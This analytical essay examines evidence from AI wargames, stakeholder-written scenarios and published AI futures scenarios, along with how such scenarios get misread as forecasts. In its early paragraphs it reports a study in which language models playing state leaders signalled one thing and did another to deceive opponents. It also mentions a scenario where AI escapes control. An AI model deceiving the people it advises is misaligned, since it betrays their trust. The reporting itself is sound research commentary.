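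A language model's ability to reproduce past events is limited evidence that it can predict new ones. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) describes an earlier project, WarAgent, that used language models to simulate the two world wars. A model that has read thousands of accounts of 1914 may reproduce the outbreak of war from memory without being able to work out how an unfamiliar crisis would unfold.

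Wargames played by language models are much better evidence about the models than about people. In a 2026 study by Payne, summarised in *LLMs as Strategic Actors* (2026), leading models played the heads of rival states in a nuclear crisis lasting several turns. They signalled one thing and did another, reasoned about what the opponent believed, and assessed their own strategic abilities. The game shows that these models can deceive an opponent when they play such a role. That conclusion doesn't depend on how humans would play, and it matters to any government considering a model as a military adviser. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* similarly tests models as military decision-makers for legal risk, moral harm and regional bias.

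A model's behaviour in a wargame still depends on its instructions. A model that deceives in a nuclear crisis game might not do so as an adviser, and another model might behave differently in the same role. Comparing studies won't necessarily explain such differences. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* builds on a 2024 experiment by Rivera and colleagues in which models ran countries in simulated crises, but it uses different country descriptions, scenarios, actions and models. If the two studies disagreed, any of these four changes could be the cause. *LLMs as Strategic Actors* instead places several models in the same simulations, which universities and professionals already use, with fixed roles and a limited set of actions, so it can show how the models differ from one another.

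*Red Kraken*, from the American think tank CSIS, shows how easily people can turn a model's moves into a claim about a country. In the exercise, an AI agent of the same name plays China against a human American team. Each side places tokens on targets such as ports, railways and airlines, and wins a target if it has at least three more tokens there than its opponent. The Americans spread their defences, and the agent concentrated its attack on West Coast ports and disrupted them for three to five days. CSIS compares the pattern to Volt Typhoon, a Chinese-backed hacking group that has gained lasting access to American infrastructure.

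The scoring rule largely explains the move. Suppose each side has 12 tokens and there are four targets, with three American tokens on each. An attacker who spreads out evenly ties everywhere and wins nothing, while one who puts six tokens on each of two targets wins both. Any competent attacker would concentrate, whether playing China, Russia or a criminal gang, so the move is little evidence of Beijing's plans. Volt Typhoon's record in real networks is better evidence, and it was available before the game began.

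## What can be learned from the scenarios and judgements of stakeholders?

Most players in AI wargames are officials, analysts or other professionals. Researchers who want to hear from the people who will live with AI often use short written stories instead. Some ask stakeholders, the people a technology affects, to write scenarios, while others ask them to judge scenarios written by someone else. Still others have analysts or language models imagine what stakeholders would think.

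A journalist's story is evidence of what that journalist fears, hopes for or takes for granted, and a rating is evidence of how one reader reacts to one text. An imagined viewpoint is evidence of the analyst's or model's assumptions about stakeholders. It is evidence about the stakeholders themselves only if someone has checked it against what they say.

### Stories by readers, journalists and programmers

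In *Anticipating Impacts*, an early example of the first method, Kieslich, Diakopoulos and Helberger (2023) asked residents of the European Union to write stories of about 300 words in which generative AI harms the news environment five years in the future. They recruited news consumers, technology developers, and content creators such as journalists and copywriters, and told each writer to choose a main character from their own group. They collected 156 stories, dropped 20 that were off topic and 17 that showed signs of AI writing, and analysed the remaining 119.

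In one story, an illustrator finds that an AI has reworked his drawing without permission. Others feature hackers at a radio station or reporters who lose their jobs because they cannot keep up with new tools. The researchers sorted the harms into ten themes and fifty specific impacts. Damage to the quality of news appeared in nearly every story.

The method is good at producing a list like this because one coherent story is enough to add a concern, however unusual the writer. The stories described the moral trade-offs that people who work in the news face, which earlier expert reviews of language models and image generators had mostly left out. In answers to a follow-up question, writers also proposed rules that were not prominent in the debate on the EU's AI Act, such as letting only vetted people use generative AI or keeping it out of war reporting.

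The absence of a concern from the list means much less. If one person in a hundred would raise a concern, the chance that none of 119 writers raises it is 0.99^119, or about 30 percent. Instructions can also affect which concerns appear. No story mentioned the environmental costs of AI, which experts often list, and Kieslich and colleagues point out that their task had directed attention to the media.

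The number of stories about an impact does not show how likely that impact is. The researchers asked only for harms, so a count can't show whether harm is more likely than benefit. They also paid a bonus for the best tenth of the stories, judged partly on creativity. Many writers had probably read the same newspaper articles about fake news and job losses, so their agreement on these impacts does not amount to 119 independent observations.

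Later workshops show how much participants' scenarios depend on what they are asked to write. *How Generative AI Empowers Attackers and Defenders Across the Trust & Safety Landscape* (2026) asked participants for an optimistic story, set two years ahead, in which generative AI reduces harm in their field. Counting the successes in those stories would only measure how well people followed the instruction. Participants in *When Your Boss Is an AI Bot* (2025) wrote about AI copies of managers and deliberately exaggerated familiar office life. The researchers made sound use of the exaggeration to bring out what people assume about authority and delegation.

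### Do the groups really differ?

In the news study, news consumers raised most of the harms to well-being, technology developers favoured technical remedies, and content creators stressed copyright. When asked about a duty to label AI-generated content, 29 percent of content creators said it would not help in their story, compared with 18 percent of developers and 15 percent of consumers.

These patterns make sense and are a good reason to ask all three groups, but they are weak measurements of how the groups differ. If the groups did not differ at all, a gap as large as the one between content creators and everyone else would still appear more than one time in ten. The study also marks which groups mentioned each of the fifty impacts, but an impact that 5 percent of people in every group would raise has a 17 percent chance of being absent from the 35 consumers' stories. With fifty impacts,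 some of the apparent differences must be due to chance. The evidence can also be thin for a whole theme, as it is for security. The text attributes this theme to the technology developers, but the accompanying table attributes one of its two impacts to news consumers and illustrates the theme with a consumer's story.

Kieslich, Helberger and Diakopoulos (2024), in *My Future with My Chatbot*, analysed stories about personal chatbots by 106 Americans, who could describe good outcomes as well as bad ones. Forty-seven stories described benefits for individuals, such as encouragement or saved time, and only five described benefits for society. Forty described harms to individuals, and 26 described harms to society, such as unemployment. Because the writers had this choice, these counts are better evidence of attitudes than those from the news study.

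The researchers then asked each writer why the impacts mattered. This part of the study comes closest to normative scenarios because it shows what people want to protect. Many of the answers concern human contact, creativity and the ability to think for oneself. A chatbot that never made an error could still damage all of these, so a regulator who checks only whether chatbots work safely would miss much of what these writers care about. One writer feared that chatbots would lead people to abandon religion. A single mention doesn't show how many people share that fear, but it is a reason to ask religious groups about it.

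Kieslich and colleagues also looked for links between the writers' backgrounds and their stories. The only statistically significant result was that white writers described undesirable impacts more often, in 59 percent of their stories against 44 percent for the others. But the researchers tested nine background variables in each of two models, and with 18 tests at the usual 5 percent threshold, about one should be significant by chance. They call the analysis underpowered and exploratory, and the finding is best treated as a hypothesis to test in a larger survey.

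Neither sample represents a population. In the news study, 106 of the 119 writers were White and 84 had at least a bachelor's degree. The chatbot study reached only fluent English speakers who had signed up to an online panel.

Kieslich and colleagues classify the news stories as exploratory, which tells readers how to use them. It is hard to know how common such clarity is, because the 2025 review of 59 computing papers by Barnett and colleagues does not count how many state their type of scenario or its limits. The main term was "speculative design" in 33 of the papers and "scenario-based" in 19, and neither term shows whether a scenario is predictive, exploratory or normative.

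### Ratings of a law that works

Researchers can compare reactions more fairly when everyone reads the same stories. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026) gave each participant nine tasks that an AI agent might take over, one drawn at random from each of nine areas of life, in descriptions of similar length and tone. Because tasks were assigned at random, a large gap between the ratings of two tasks in the same area would probably reflect the tasks rather than the people who rated them.

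Ratings can also come from better samples, because a rating takes less effort than a story. *Trade-Offs in Deploying Legal AI* (2026) surveyed Germans in June 2025, using quotas to match the public in age, gender and education. The participants read about a tenant and a landlord who both consult generative AI, then judged whether the risks outweighed the benefits. This supports claims about German opinion much better than the 119 stories could. But quotas correct only for the traits they cover, and people who answer online surveys may trust technology more than others of the same age and education. People might also judge AI advice in a criminal case quite differently from advice in a dispute over a flat.

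*Simulating Policy Impacts* (Barnett, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2024), a more ambitious study, used ratings to evaluate a law. The researchers had GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI, write stories set in the United States in 2029, each showing one of the fifty harms from the news study. They then gave GPT-4 the text of Article 50 of the EU AI Act and told it to rewrite each story as if the article were in force. Article 50 requires AI companies to mark what their systems generate, and requires publishers to disclose AI-written text on matters of public interest. Discarding the harms that GPT-4 failed to depict left 117 pairs of stories about 39 harms. Each of 234 people in the United States then read three pairs and rated every story from 1 to 5 on several scales.

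Average severity was 3.66 without the law and 0.38 lower with it. Raters also thought the harm would affect somewhat fewer people. Severity fell clearly for labour and politics, among other themes, but did not change significantly for security, social cohesion and education. It rose slightly for media fatigue, but the increase was not statistically significant.

These results show that readers found the rewritten stories less grim, but not that the law reduces harm, because GPT-4 decided what the law would do. In one original story, an AI news generator invents a scandal and a candidate drops out of the race. In the rewritten version, the article carries a label and readers all pay attention to the fact-checkers. Article 50 does not make readers pay attention to fact-checkers. GPT-4 added that step, and raters responded to the better outcome that followed. The study's discussion acknowledges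 that the stories largely assume effective enforcement.

Writers in the earlier news study had doubted this step. Several predicted that people would stop noticing the labels, as they do with warnings on cigarette packets, and that malicious users would ignore the rule. Stories in which half the readers overlook the label might have received quite different ratings.

GPT-4 could also get the law wrong. In one rewritten story, the heroine trusts news labelled "AI-generated" because in that world the label means a person has reviewed it. Article 50 is closer to the reverse, since a publisher need not label an article that a person has reviewed and for which someone takes editorial responsibility. Raters who found the story's world reassuring were partly judging a rule that Article 50 does not contain.

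Rewriting the stories might also lower the ratings, because the first prompt told GPT-4 to depict risks or negative impacts and the second did not repeat this instruction. Researchers could check by having the model rewrite the same stories under an irrelevant law, such as one on parking. If severity still fell by 0.2, about half of the measured effect would not be due to Article 50. The evidence for single themes is weaker still. Legal rights had the largest drop, 0.89, but that figure comes from only three pairs of stories, all about copyright.

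Raters also scored plausibility, averaging 3.94 out of 5. Adding the law hardly changed the average, so raters could imagine both versions, but this doesn't show how likely either is.

Finding out whether labels reduce harm requires measuring harm, for example by comparing how many people believe false stories before and after the rule takes effect. Barnett and colleagues suggest measurements of this kind and offer their method as an inexpensive first step that shows where to look. It can serve that purpose as long as nobody drops a measure just because it scored badly, since GPT-4 may have failed to generate a description of how the measure would help. The same caution applies to *Informing AI Policy Assessment using Large-Scale Simulation of Interventions* (2026), in which a model rewrites stories to include measures such as tools that identify AI-written articles.

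### Stakeholders that a model imagines

Some researchers simulate stakeholders instead of consulting them. In *Who Sees the Risk?*, Yadav, Gajcin and colleagues (2025) had language models predict how different stakeholders would judge the risks of medical AI, self-driving cars and fraud detection. They report that the stakeholder's perspective significantly influences how a risk appears. This finding describes the models, which gave different answers when asked to take different points of view. Real patients and doctors may disagree less than the models predicted, or about something else.

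Whether language models can stand in for stakeholders, as with those that play ministers in wargames, has to be tested by comparing them with people. *ECHO* (2025) makes this comparison possible. A model lists the stakeholders in a field and writes a short story for each combination of a stakeholder and a type of AI bias. Both people and models then identify the harm in each story by choosing from a fixed list, so the design can show who worries about which known harm but can't easily uncover new ones.

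Scenarios written by models can also omit important kinds of harm. When Barnett, Kieslich and Diakopoulos asked GPT-4 for ten stories about harm to well-being without naming a specific harm, nine were about mental harm and none was about physical harm, which the human writers had mentioned. The model could not produce a usable story about discrimination, perhaps because of its safety training. Today's models write far better, but well-written scenarios can still leave out harms, and the people best placed to notice the omissions are those whom the researchers did not include.

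*Small-world Networks of Agents Brainstorm AI Risks to Support Ideation* (2026), in which simulated stakeholders discuss chatbot companions, acknowledges that its agents lack the lived experience and normative authority of real communities. A better model might accurately predict what a community would say, but it still would not have the authority to speak for that community, just as a pollster who knows how you will vote has no right to vote for you. *A Framework for Using and Evaluating LLMs as Surrogate Experts* (2026), which has models answer security surveys, likewise warns against treating their answers as an expert consensus or the view of a population.

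Analysts can imagine viewpoints too, and *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (2026) shows a careful way to do it. Workshop participants first examined public registers of the algorithms that authorities use. Some doubted that freedom of information requests would help anyone, because the register did not make clear which department handles them. The analysts then wrote scenarios of how things could go wrong, ranging from the official who checks the algorithm's output to political pressure. They noted where participants' contributions had informed the scenarios, so readers can tell what citizens said from what analysts added.

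### From many preferences to one goal

A normative scenario needs one goal, or at least an order of priorities. Even if researchers have reliable evidence of what each stakeholder wants, somebody still has to choose a rule for combining those preferences.

In *Envisioning Stakeholder-Action Pairs to Mitigate Negative Impacts of AI*, Barnett, Kieslich and colleagues (2025) showed 40 Americans some of the GPT-4 stories and asked who should do what to prevent the harm. After merging duplicates, they had 228 proposals, such as "schools should promote healthy behavior" in the use of AI. Then 86 other people rated how much they agreed with each proposal and whether its priority was low, medium or high.

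The answer to "who should act?" depends on whether one counts all proposals or only those rated highest. Government was the most common actor overall, at 27 percent of proposals. Among the five proposals with the highest average priority for each harm, it had only 10 percent, behind news publishers, technology companies and schools. People often proposed bans on AI, but raters ranked them near the bottom. A policymaker who read only the first survey would conclude that the public wants the government to act and to ban things, which is nearly the opposite of what the second survey suggests.

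The researchers ranked the proposals by average priority, counting low as 1, medium as 2 and high as 3. This is reasonable, but other reasonable rules can produce a different winner. Suppose 60 of 100 people give proposal A high priority and 40 give it low priority, while 30 give proposal B high priority and 70 give it medium. B wins on average priority, 2.3 to 2.2, but A wins if proposals are ranked by the number of high ratings. Averaging can therefore favour a proposal that nobody rates low over one that a majority considers urgent.

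Earlier, to pick ten harms to study, the team gave severity twice the weight of each other rating. One of the researchers then replaced three of the top ten with harms that seemed easier to address through policy. The team also left out some proposals that no policy could carry out, such as families talking about the news together. Each choice is defensible, and the paper reports them all, so readers can see that the final ranking combines the participants' preferences with the researchers' judgement. When experts vote on which scenarios to publish, as they did for the British government, somebody also has to set the question and the voting rule.

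Majority voting doesn't remove the problem. For example, three equally large groups might be choosing between labels on AI content, licences for newsrooms that use AI, and school lessons about AI.

| Group | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readers | Labels | Licences | Lessons |
| Journalists | Licences | Lessons | Labels |
| Developers | Lessons | Labels | Licences |

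Two of three groups prefer labels to licences, two prefer licences to lessons, and two prefer lessons to labels. Whatever they choose, a two-thirds majority would prefer another option. If they vote on two options first and put the winner against the third, the third always wins, so whoever sets the order of voting decides the outcome. The Marquis de Condorcet described this paradox in 1785. In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that with three or more options, no rule for turning individual rankings into a group ranking can meet a short list of conditions that most people would consider fair.

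Groups can still make decisions, and often do, but anyone reporting that "stakeholders want X" should state the rule that produced X, and preferably whether another rule would also produce it.

### Does taking part make a goal legitimate?

People who favour participatory methods can reply that accuracy is not the main point. Everyone has more reason to accept a goal that affected people helped to choose than one that a few experts wrote down. *From Prediction to Foresight* (2025) argues that participation gives communities a sense of ownership over the future and lets them shape it to reflect their values.

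The reply is persuasive against plans like *AI 2040*, in which a small team of writers describes how the whole world should handle superintelligence. People in other countries would bear the consequences, and even if the plan is good, they can fairly object that nobody asked them.

Whether participation answers that objection depends on what the participants could decide. The review of computing research sorts its 59 papers by how much power they gave participants. In 21, participants only gave feedback or picked from options, while in five they had authority over the outcome. One of those five worked with the ovaHimba, an Indigenous people in Namibia and Angola, who walked through their own communities and discussed which technology they would like there. The people choosing were largely those who would live with the choice, so few others could complain of being left out.

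The 126 people in the study of proposals, by contrast, were paid a few dollars each on a survey website and had not been chosen to speak for the public. The second group took a median of 12 minutes to read three stories and rate up to 42 proposals, which leaves at most 17 seconds per proposal for someone who rated all 42. Answers given that quickly are first reactions, and people might change their minds after hearing from someone who would lose out from the proposal. Barnett and colleagues want to inform policymakers, not replace them, and they say that real policy documents would need much larger, representative samples from the places concerned.

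A representative sample could show that most people favour a measure, but some measures are wrong even if most people favour them. Minorities need as much protection from goals the majority supports as from goals experts set. For example, participants proposed that governments punish people who share false information. The researchers call this politically fraught and potentially dangerous, since a government could use such a power against its critics.

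Researchers could test whether public participation makes people more willing to accept a decision they dislike. They could tell one group that officials had chosen a certain rule and another that a citizens' panel had chosen it, then ask the people who dislike the rule whether they would accept it anyway. Clearly higher acceptance in the second group would show that participation has this effect, but not that the rule works or that people ought to accept it. Whether they ought to accept it depends on how fairly the panel was chosen, how well informed it was and whether it was free to reject the options in front of it.

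## How do scenarios come to be read as forecasts?

The people who rated GPT-4's stories about AI judged how plausible the events were, not how likely. Other readers often confuse the two. Extra detail can make a story seem more probable, and imagining an event can make people expect it. Journalists then report a shorter version, under headlines that rarely include caveats.

### Stories that seem likelier than their endings

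The psychologists Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, tested whether people respect the rule that an added detail can't make a claim more probable. They told 142 students about Linda, a fictional, outspoken 31-year-old who had studied philosophy and taken part in anti-nuclear demonstrations. They asked which was more probable, that Linda is a bank teller or that she is a bank teller and active in the feminist movement. Every feminist bank teller is a bank teller, but 85 percent chose the second answer.

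The students may have taken "bank teller" to mean a bank teller who is not a feminist. To check, Tversky and Kahneman had 119 others rate the probability of each statement on a scale, which gave them no reason to read it that way. Still, 82 percent rated the detailed statement higher. Among graduate students who had taken several statistics courses, 36 percent did. When they left out the description and called Linda only a "31-year-old woman", nearly everyone got the order right. The students had apparently judged how well each statement fitted the description instead of how probable it was.

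People make the same mistake about future events. In October 1980 the researchers asked 93 people to suppose that the tennis champion Björn Borg would reach the next Wimbledon final. Seventy-two percent thought he was more likely to lose the first set but win the match than to lose the first set.

Professional forecasters did no better at a conference in Istanbul in 1982. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations in 1983, and their average was 0.14 percent. Another group estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two countries would then break off relations. Their average was 0.47 percent, more than three times as high.

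Each forecaster saw only one version, so no individual broke the rule. The first group may not have thought of Poland, in which case the story helped the second group notice a route they might have missed. A reader of an AI scenario may be right to raise their estimate of its ending for the same reason, but that doesn't justify expecting the particular route the story takes.

Tversky and Kahneman suggest that people find it easier to judge how likely an effect is given its cause than how likely both are to happen, and that the first estimate raises the second. A reader of *AI 2027* might ask whether the United States would race after China stole its best model, answer "probably", and feel that they had also judged how likely the theft was. Tversky and Kahneman accept that scenarios can stimulate the imagination and show that an outcome is feasible, but warn that scenarios can be highly misleading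 as the main tool for estimating probabilities.

### Imagining an event

Imagining an event can raise expectations of it. In *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event*, Carroll (1978) asked 97 students before the 1976 American presidential election to imagine either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford winning. Those who had imagined a Carter win rated it as more likely than those who had imagined a Ford win did. This happened even though the students knew they were only imagining, and asking them to explain the imagined result as well made no difference. In a second experiment, students who imagined a college football team having a good season were more likely to predict that it would be invited to a major bowl game, but their predictions of its record did not change.

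How easily people can imagine a possibility also affects how seriously they take it. In *Thinking About Low-Probability Events*, mock jurors who could easily picture other people whose DNA would match the evidence gave more weight to the defendant's claim that the match was a coincidence.

A story can also affect people without changing any probability they would state. In *The As-If Machine* (Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), people wrote stories about their own lives with an AI system's help. In one experiment, the stories were about cuts to science funding delaying a medical appointment, and in another, they were about an attack on satellites disrupting an ordinary day. The risk felt closer to the writers than to people who read an expert's story on the subject, by 0.36 and 0.38 standard deviations respectively.

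Support for preventive policy rose by 0.54 standard deviations for satellites and by only 0.16 for science funding. In the science case, the difference from people who had written about something unrelated was not statistically significant. The researchers did not ask participants how likely they thought the events were, so participants may have become more willing to act without thinking the events more likely. A minister could react to an AI scenario in the same way.

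### Do scenarios change experts' minds?

Some planners hope that seeing several contrasting futures will make experts less sure of themselves. Two early experiments with students produced conflicting results. In 1993 Paul Schoemaker found that business students gave wider ranges after using scenarios. In 1996 Kuhn and Sniezek found that undergraduates became more confident than a control group in forecasts of the next five decades.

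In *Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts' Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions*, Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues (2014) studied experts advising American transport agencies on real projects such as highways and ports. The experts recommended for or against each project before a workshop, again after working with one scenario, and once more after seeing them all. At an ocean port, 69 percent of individual judgements changed between the first answers and the last. But average confidence hardly changed, going from 81.1 to 81.4 percent.

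The effect of a single scenario is more worrying. When experts changed their judgement of a project, 63 percent of the changes were in its favour if it was useful in their scenario, and 69 percent were against it if it was wasteful there. Yet the question was about the next 30 years, whatever they might bring. The organisers had assigned the scenarios at random, so the experts had no reason to think their own scenario was likelier, but many let it influence their advice about the actual future.

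The study had no control group, and some experts may have learned something about a project that applied in any future. Experts who were certain at the start changed only about 36 percent of their judgements after one scenario, compared with 71 percent for all experts.

AI experts may be even harder to persuade. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) gave each expert one of four short texts. One came from *Situational Awareness*, in which Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argues that AGI by 2027 is plausible. Another was a magazine article that did not mention AGI. None of the texts changed beliefs significantly, and one respondent dismissed a text as "just the usual dramatic narrativization of events". But only 87 experts continued past the reading, about 22 per text, and they spent less than five minutes on it, so the survey could easily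 have missed a modest effect.

### A high-emissions scenario becomes "business as usual"

Climate science has the best-documented case of a scenario that people came to read as a forecast. Researchers developed RCP8.5 as one of several pathways for the IPCC's 2014 assessment. It describes a future with very high emissions, in which extra heating reaches 8.5 watts per square metre in 2100. According to the Pacific Climate Impacts Consortium (2021), a Canadian research centre, both scientists and journalists widely described it as "business as usual". Inside Climate News' *Worst Case Climate Scenario Might Be (Slightly) Less Dire Than Thought* repeated the phrase while reporting the criticism of it.

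"Business as usual" can mean a world without new climate policy or the world we are heading for. RCP8.5 fits the first meaning only loosely, because it is near the top of the range of paths a world without climate policy could follow, and it fits the second even less well.

In a January 2020 comment in *Nature*, *Emissions – the 'business as usual' story is misleading*, Zeke Hausfather and Glen Peters corrected the reading of RCP8.5 as business as usual. They pointed out that the scenario needs a fivefold increase in coal use by the end of the century, and estimated the likely warming under current policies at about 3°C. Scientific American reported that one of their concerns was that an unreasonable scenario could make the Paris Agreement's targets look less achievable than they are.

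The climate scientist Mann (2020) objected a day or so later, in *The STORY about the ‘business as usual’ story is misleading*, that their comment was itself misleading. Later that year Christopher Schwalm and colleagues defended the scenario in *PNAS*. They found that total carbon dioxide emissions since 2005 had stayed within 1 percent of it, and that it was the best match for stated policies up to the middle of the century. These findings are a good argument for using the scenario to plan for 2050, but they give little support to its second half of the century, when most of its coal use occurs, just as the early success of *AI 2027* gives little support to its later chapters.

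RCP8.5 is also useful even if it is unlikely. Engineers can use it to test whether a sea wall would survive an extreme case. Thawing ground could also release carbon, which might leave more carbon dioxide in the air than human emissions alone would suggest.

Calling RCP8.5 "business as usual" affects what people conclude about a policy. The climate modeller Gavin Schmidt (2020), in *BAU wow wow*, was happy to drop the label but thought the change "not very substantive". Suppose, however, that farmers would lose 100 under RCP8.5 and 40 on a more likely path, and that a policy would limit the loss to 30. An analyst who takes RCP8.5 as the baseline would conclude that the policy saves 70, when it would probably save 10.

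### AI scenarios in the news

When the AI Futures Project published later dates than those in *AI 2027* at the end of 2025, news outlets reported it as if a fixed prediction had been postponed, although 2027 had only been the writers' most likely year. In a January 2026 headline, the Guardian reported that a leading expert had delayed the timeline for AI's possible destruction of humanity. Inc., a business magazine, reported that an expert had predicted the end of humanity in 2027 and was now changing the date. This misstates even the plot, in which AI kills nearly everyone in 2030, and only in one of the two endings.

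On 22 February 2026 the investment research firm Citrini Research published *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis*, written with the investor Alap Shah as a memo from June 2028. In the memo, AI has replaced white-collar workers on a vast scale, unemployment has reached 10.2 percent and the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, has fallen 38 percent (Lichtenberg, 2026).

The next day the Dow Jones index lost more than 800 points. The columnist DePorre (2026) called the essay the primary reason, although Citrini had clearly stated that it was not a prediction. Bloomberg's *Wall Street Doesn’t Know What to Think About AI Anymore* (2026) suggested more cautiously that a work of fiction may have partly caused the dip. Oninvest, a financial news site, reported that every stock the essay mentioned fell by several percent. But only 27 percent of all stocks rose that day, so many of the stocks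 mentioned would probably have fallen anyway. A better test would compare the companies Citrini named with similar ones that it left out.

Even if the essay caused the whole fall, investors need not have mistaken it for a forecast. Someone who raises their estimate of the chance of a 38 percent crash from 2 to 5 percent should value shares about 1.1 percent lower, while still thinking the crash unlikely. Other investors may have sold because they expected others to sell.

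Press coverage is clearer evidence of misreading. The morning after the essay came out, Turakhiya (2026) wrote in *Viral '2028 Global Intelligence Crisis' Report Models Potential AI-Driven S&P 500 Crash* that Citrini was warning that a crisis "is forming". GMT8 Press' *The founder of Citrini expressed shock over its AI prediction* (2026) called the essay a "prediction report". Six days after publication, Fortune (2026) wrote that essays of this kind "seemed to become reality", though a week of news could hardly confirm a story about 2028.

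Citrini's defence was ambiguous. TheStreet Pro quotes the firm's reply that the essay was "a scenario, not a prediction" but "rigorously constructed". Careful work can make a scenario coherent, but a reader may well take "rigorously constructed" to mean "probably right".

In *When Extraterrestrials Attacked the Stock Market*, the economist Paul Krugman compares the episode to Orson Welles's 1938 radio play about a Martian invasion. He recalls that thousands of Americans panicked, although the broadcast occasionally told listeners that it was a drama. Media historians have argued that newspapers greatly exaggerated the panic. If they are right, reports of how badly the public misreads a story also need checking.

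*Europe 2031*, an 18,000-word scenario about Europe falling behind in AI, appeared on 11 June 2026. A small group of AI researchers, investors and think-tank staff wrote it, according to Science Business' *Europe 2031 scenario offers stark message about consequences of European inaction*. The project's website, Europe 2031 (2026), calls it "disciplined imagination, not a prediction". But Europe 2031's *Summary* (2026) refers to Europe's "impending slide into irrelevance" and states that without an ambitious political agenda Europe "will lose the ability to shape its own future". The second claim is a conditional prediction and still needs support, despite the disclaimer.

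The press was more cautious than the writers. *Europe's doomsday AI scenario comes alive* (Schaefer, 2026) described the scenario as a warning against a worst case. As with RCP8.5, the same scenario can be read as the worst case or as the present course, and a government deciding how much to spend on avoiding it needs to know which it is.

### When a scenario changes what it describes

In 1948 the sociologist Robert Merton introduced the term "self-fulfilling prophecy" for a belief that makes itself come true. His example was a sound bank that fails because its customers hear that it is failing and withdraw their money. A self-defeating prophecy is a warning that leads people to prevent what it describes.

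Belief affects some outcomes more than others. Investors' beliefs help to set share prices, so a story about a crash can contribute to one. Believing that an AI system will get better at programming doesn't make it better, though the belief may attract money to the company that builds it. An arms race is more like the bank run, since each side may race only because it expects the other to.

In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018), Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh argued that talk of a race can be dangerous even if nobody is racing yet, because it discourages cooperation and careful work on safety. By this argument, the story in *AI 2027* makes a race more likely. The usual reply is that the race in the story ends badly, which gives readers a reason to avoid one.

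Which effect is stronger depends on which parts of the scenario readers believe. Someone who believes both that China will race and that AI will escape control has a strong reason to seek a deal, whereas someone who believes only the first has a reason to race harder. In May 2025 the American vice-president, J. D. Vance, told the New York Times columnist Ross Douthat that he had read Kokotajlo's work. Asked about a pause in AI development, Vance worried that China might not pause as well. The warning had reached him but hadn't persuaded him that racing was the greater danger. The scenario didn't necessarily make him keener to race, since he had already argued against heavy regulation.

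The experimental evidence is indirect. Players in RAND's Two Moonshots exercise often responded to news of a Chinese programme by wanting more American investment. The transport experts came to favour whatever was useful in their assigned future, and the story-writers became more willing to pay for protection against satellite attacks. None of these studies compares people who read about an AI race with people who did not. A researcher could run that comparison in a week and ask both groups about a treaty as well as spending.

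There is some historical evidence that warnings work. In 1974 two chemists warned that gases in spray cans and refrigerators would destroy the ozone layer, and in 1987 governments agreed to cut production of these gases. However, scientists had by then measured a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica, which may have persuaded governments more than the original warning did. An AI scenario has to persuade people before comparable evidence exists.

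A warning that works also looks wrong afterwards. Suppose a dangerous race has a 40 percent chance of happening if nobody warns of it, and each 10 points of published probability lower that chance by 5 points. A forecaster who publishes 40 percent cuts the real chance to 20 percent and will look alarmist. One who publishes 27 percent will be about right. In 1954 the economists Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani proved that a forecast can allow for its own effect in this way, provided that people's reaction doesn't jump as the forecast changes. Scenario writers can't do this calculation because they don't know how strongly, or even in which direction, their readers will react.

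A scenario can make some of the events it describes more likely and others less likely. If the Citrini essay lowered share prices, it brought about a small part of its own ending, but more expensive funding for AI companies would also make the mass layoffs less likely. Some critics of *Europe 2031* worry that American companies already use Europe's weakness in AI to lobby for looser rules. A vivid story about that weakness could then help bring about the dependence it warns of.

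### What writers can do about misreading

Disclaimers take little effort and writers should include them, but they do little to stop a scenario from being read as a forecast. Carroll's students knew that the victory they pictured was imaginary, but picturing it still affected their expectations. Most people who heard about the Citrini essay probably never saw its disclaimer, because they read about the essay somewhere else. Nobody knows how many more people would have taken it for a forecast without the disclaimer. Writers can at least avoid contradicting their own disclaimers. *Europe 2031* contradicted its disclaimer by using the word "impending".

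A second ending helps only with questions on which the endings differ. Both endings of *AI 2027* include superhuman programmers in 2027, so the second could not correct the mistake about the year. A second scenario can also distort how people judge the first. In *Contrast effects in judgmental forecasting*, a study of best and worst cases for product sales and a share index, people changed their forecasts for one scenario after seeing its opposite, although each should stand on its own. Seeing several futures did help the transport experts in one way. At a federal agency, the share who preferred the least flexible way of investing fell from 65 to 50 percent, which suggests that they took the uncertainty more seriously even if they did not report less confidence.

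Stated confidence levels give careful readers something to check, although they didn't stop newspapers from misreading *AI 2027*. Expressing them as counts instead of percentages may help. Tversky and Kahneman found that people made far fewer mistakes with detailed claims when asked how many people out of a hundred fitted each description than when asked for a percentage. Writers could say that in 100 futures like ours, they would expect the ending in 20 and this particular route to it in one. Giving both numbers would also show readers that doubting the plot is no reason to dismiss the ending.

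Taking the dates out of *AI 2040*, as Richard Ngo advised, would stop readers from mistaking the year in its title for a promise, but people may give a neutrally named scenario a more misleading label. The name "RCP8.5" contains neither a date nor a word about likelihood, and people called the scenario "business as usual". A title that states the condition, such as *If AI Automates Research in 2027*, would be safer, because someone would have to cut the "if" to turn it into a forecast. Before publishing, writers could test titles by showing the same story to several groups under different titles and asking each group how likely it is.

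## Should scenarios be given probabilities before they guide a decision?

Scenario writers could prevent some misreading by saying how likely each scenario is, but many refuse, some for good reasons. Climate researchers argued in 2000 and 2001 over whether to assign such probabilities, and people who plan for advanced AI now face the same question.

### The dispute over the climate scenarios

In 2000 the IPCC published 40 scenarios of greenhouse gas emissions up to 2100, built from six computer models and four storylines about how the world might develop. In scenario A1FI, a rich, globalised world keeps burning fossil fuels, while in B1 the world is just as globalised but cleaner and more equal. The IPCC's *Special Report on Emissions Scenarios* gives none of the 40 a probability and states that no scenario is the most likely. In 2001 the IPCC used the scenarios to estimate that the world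 would warm by 1.4 to 5.8°C over the century. The top of its previous range had been 3.5°C, and the IPCC did not say how likely warming of 5.8°C was.

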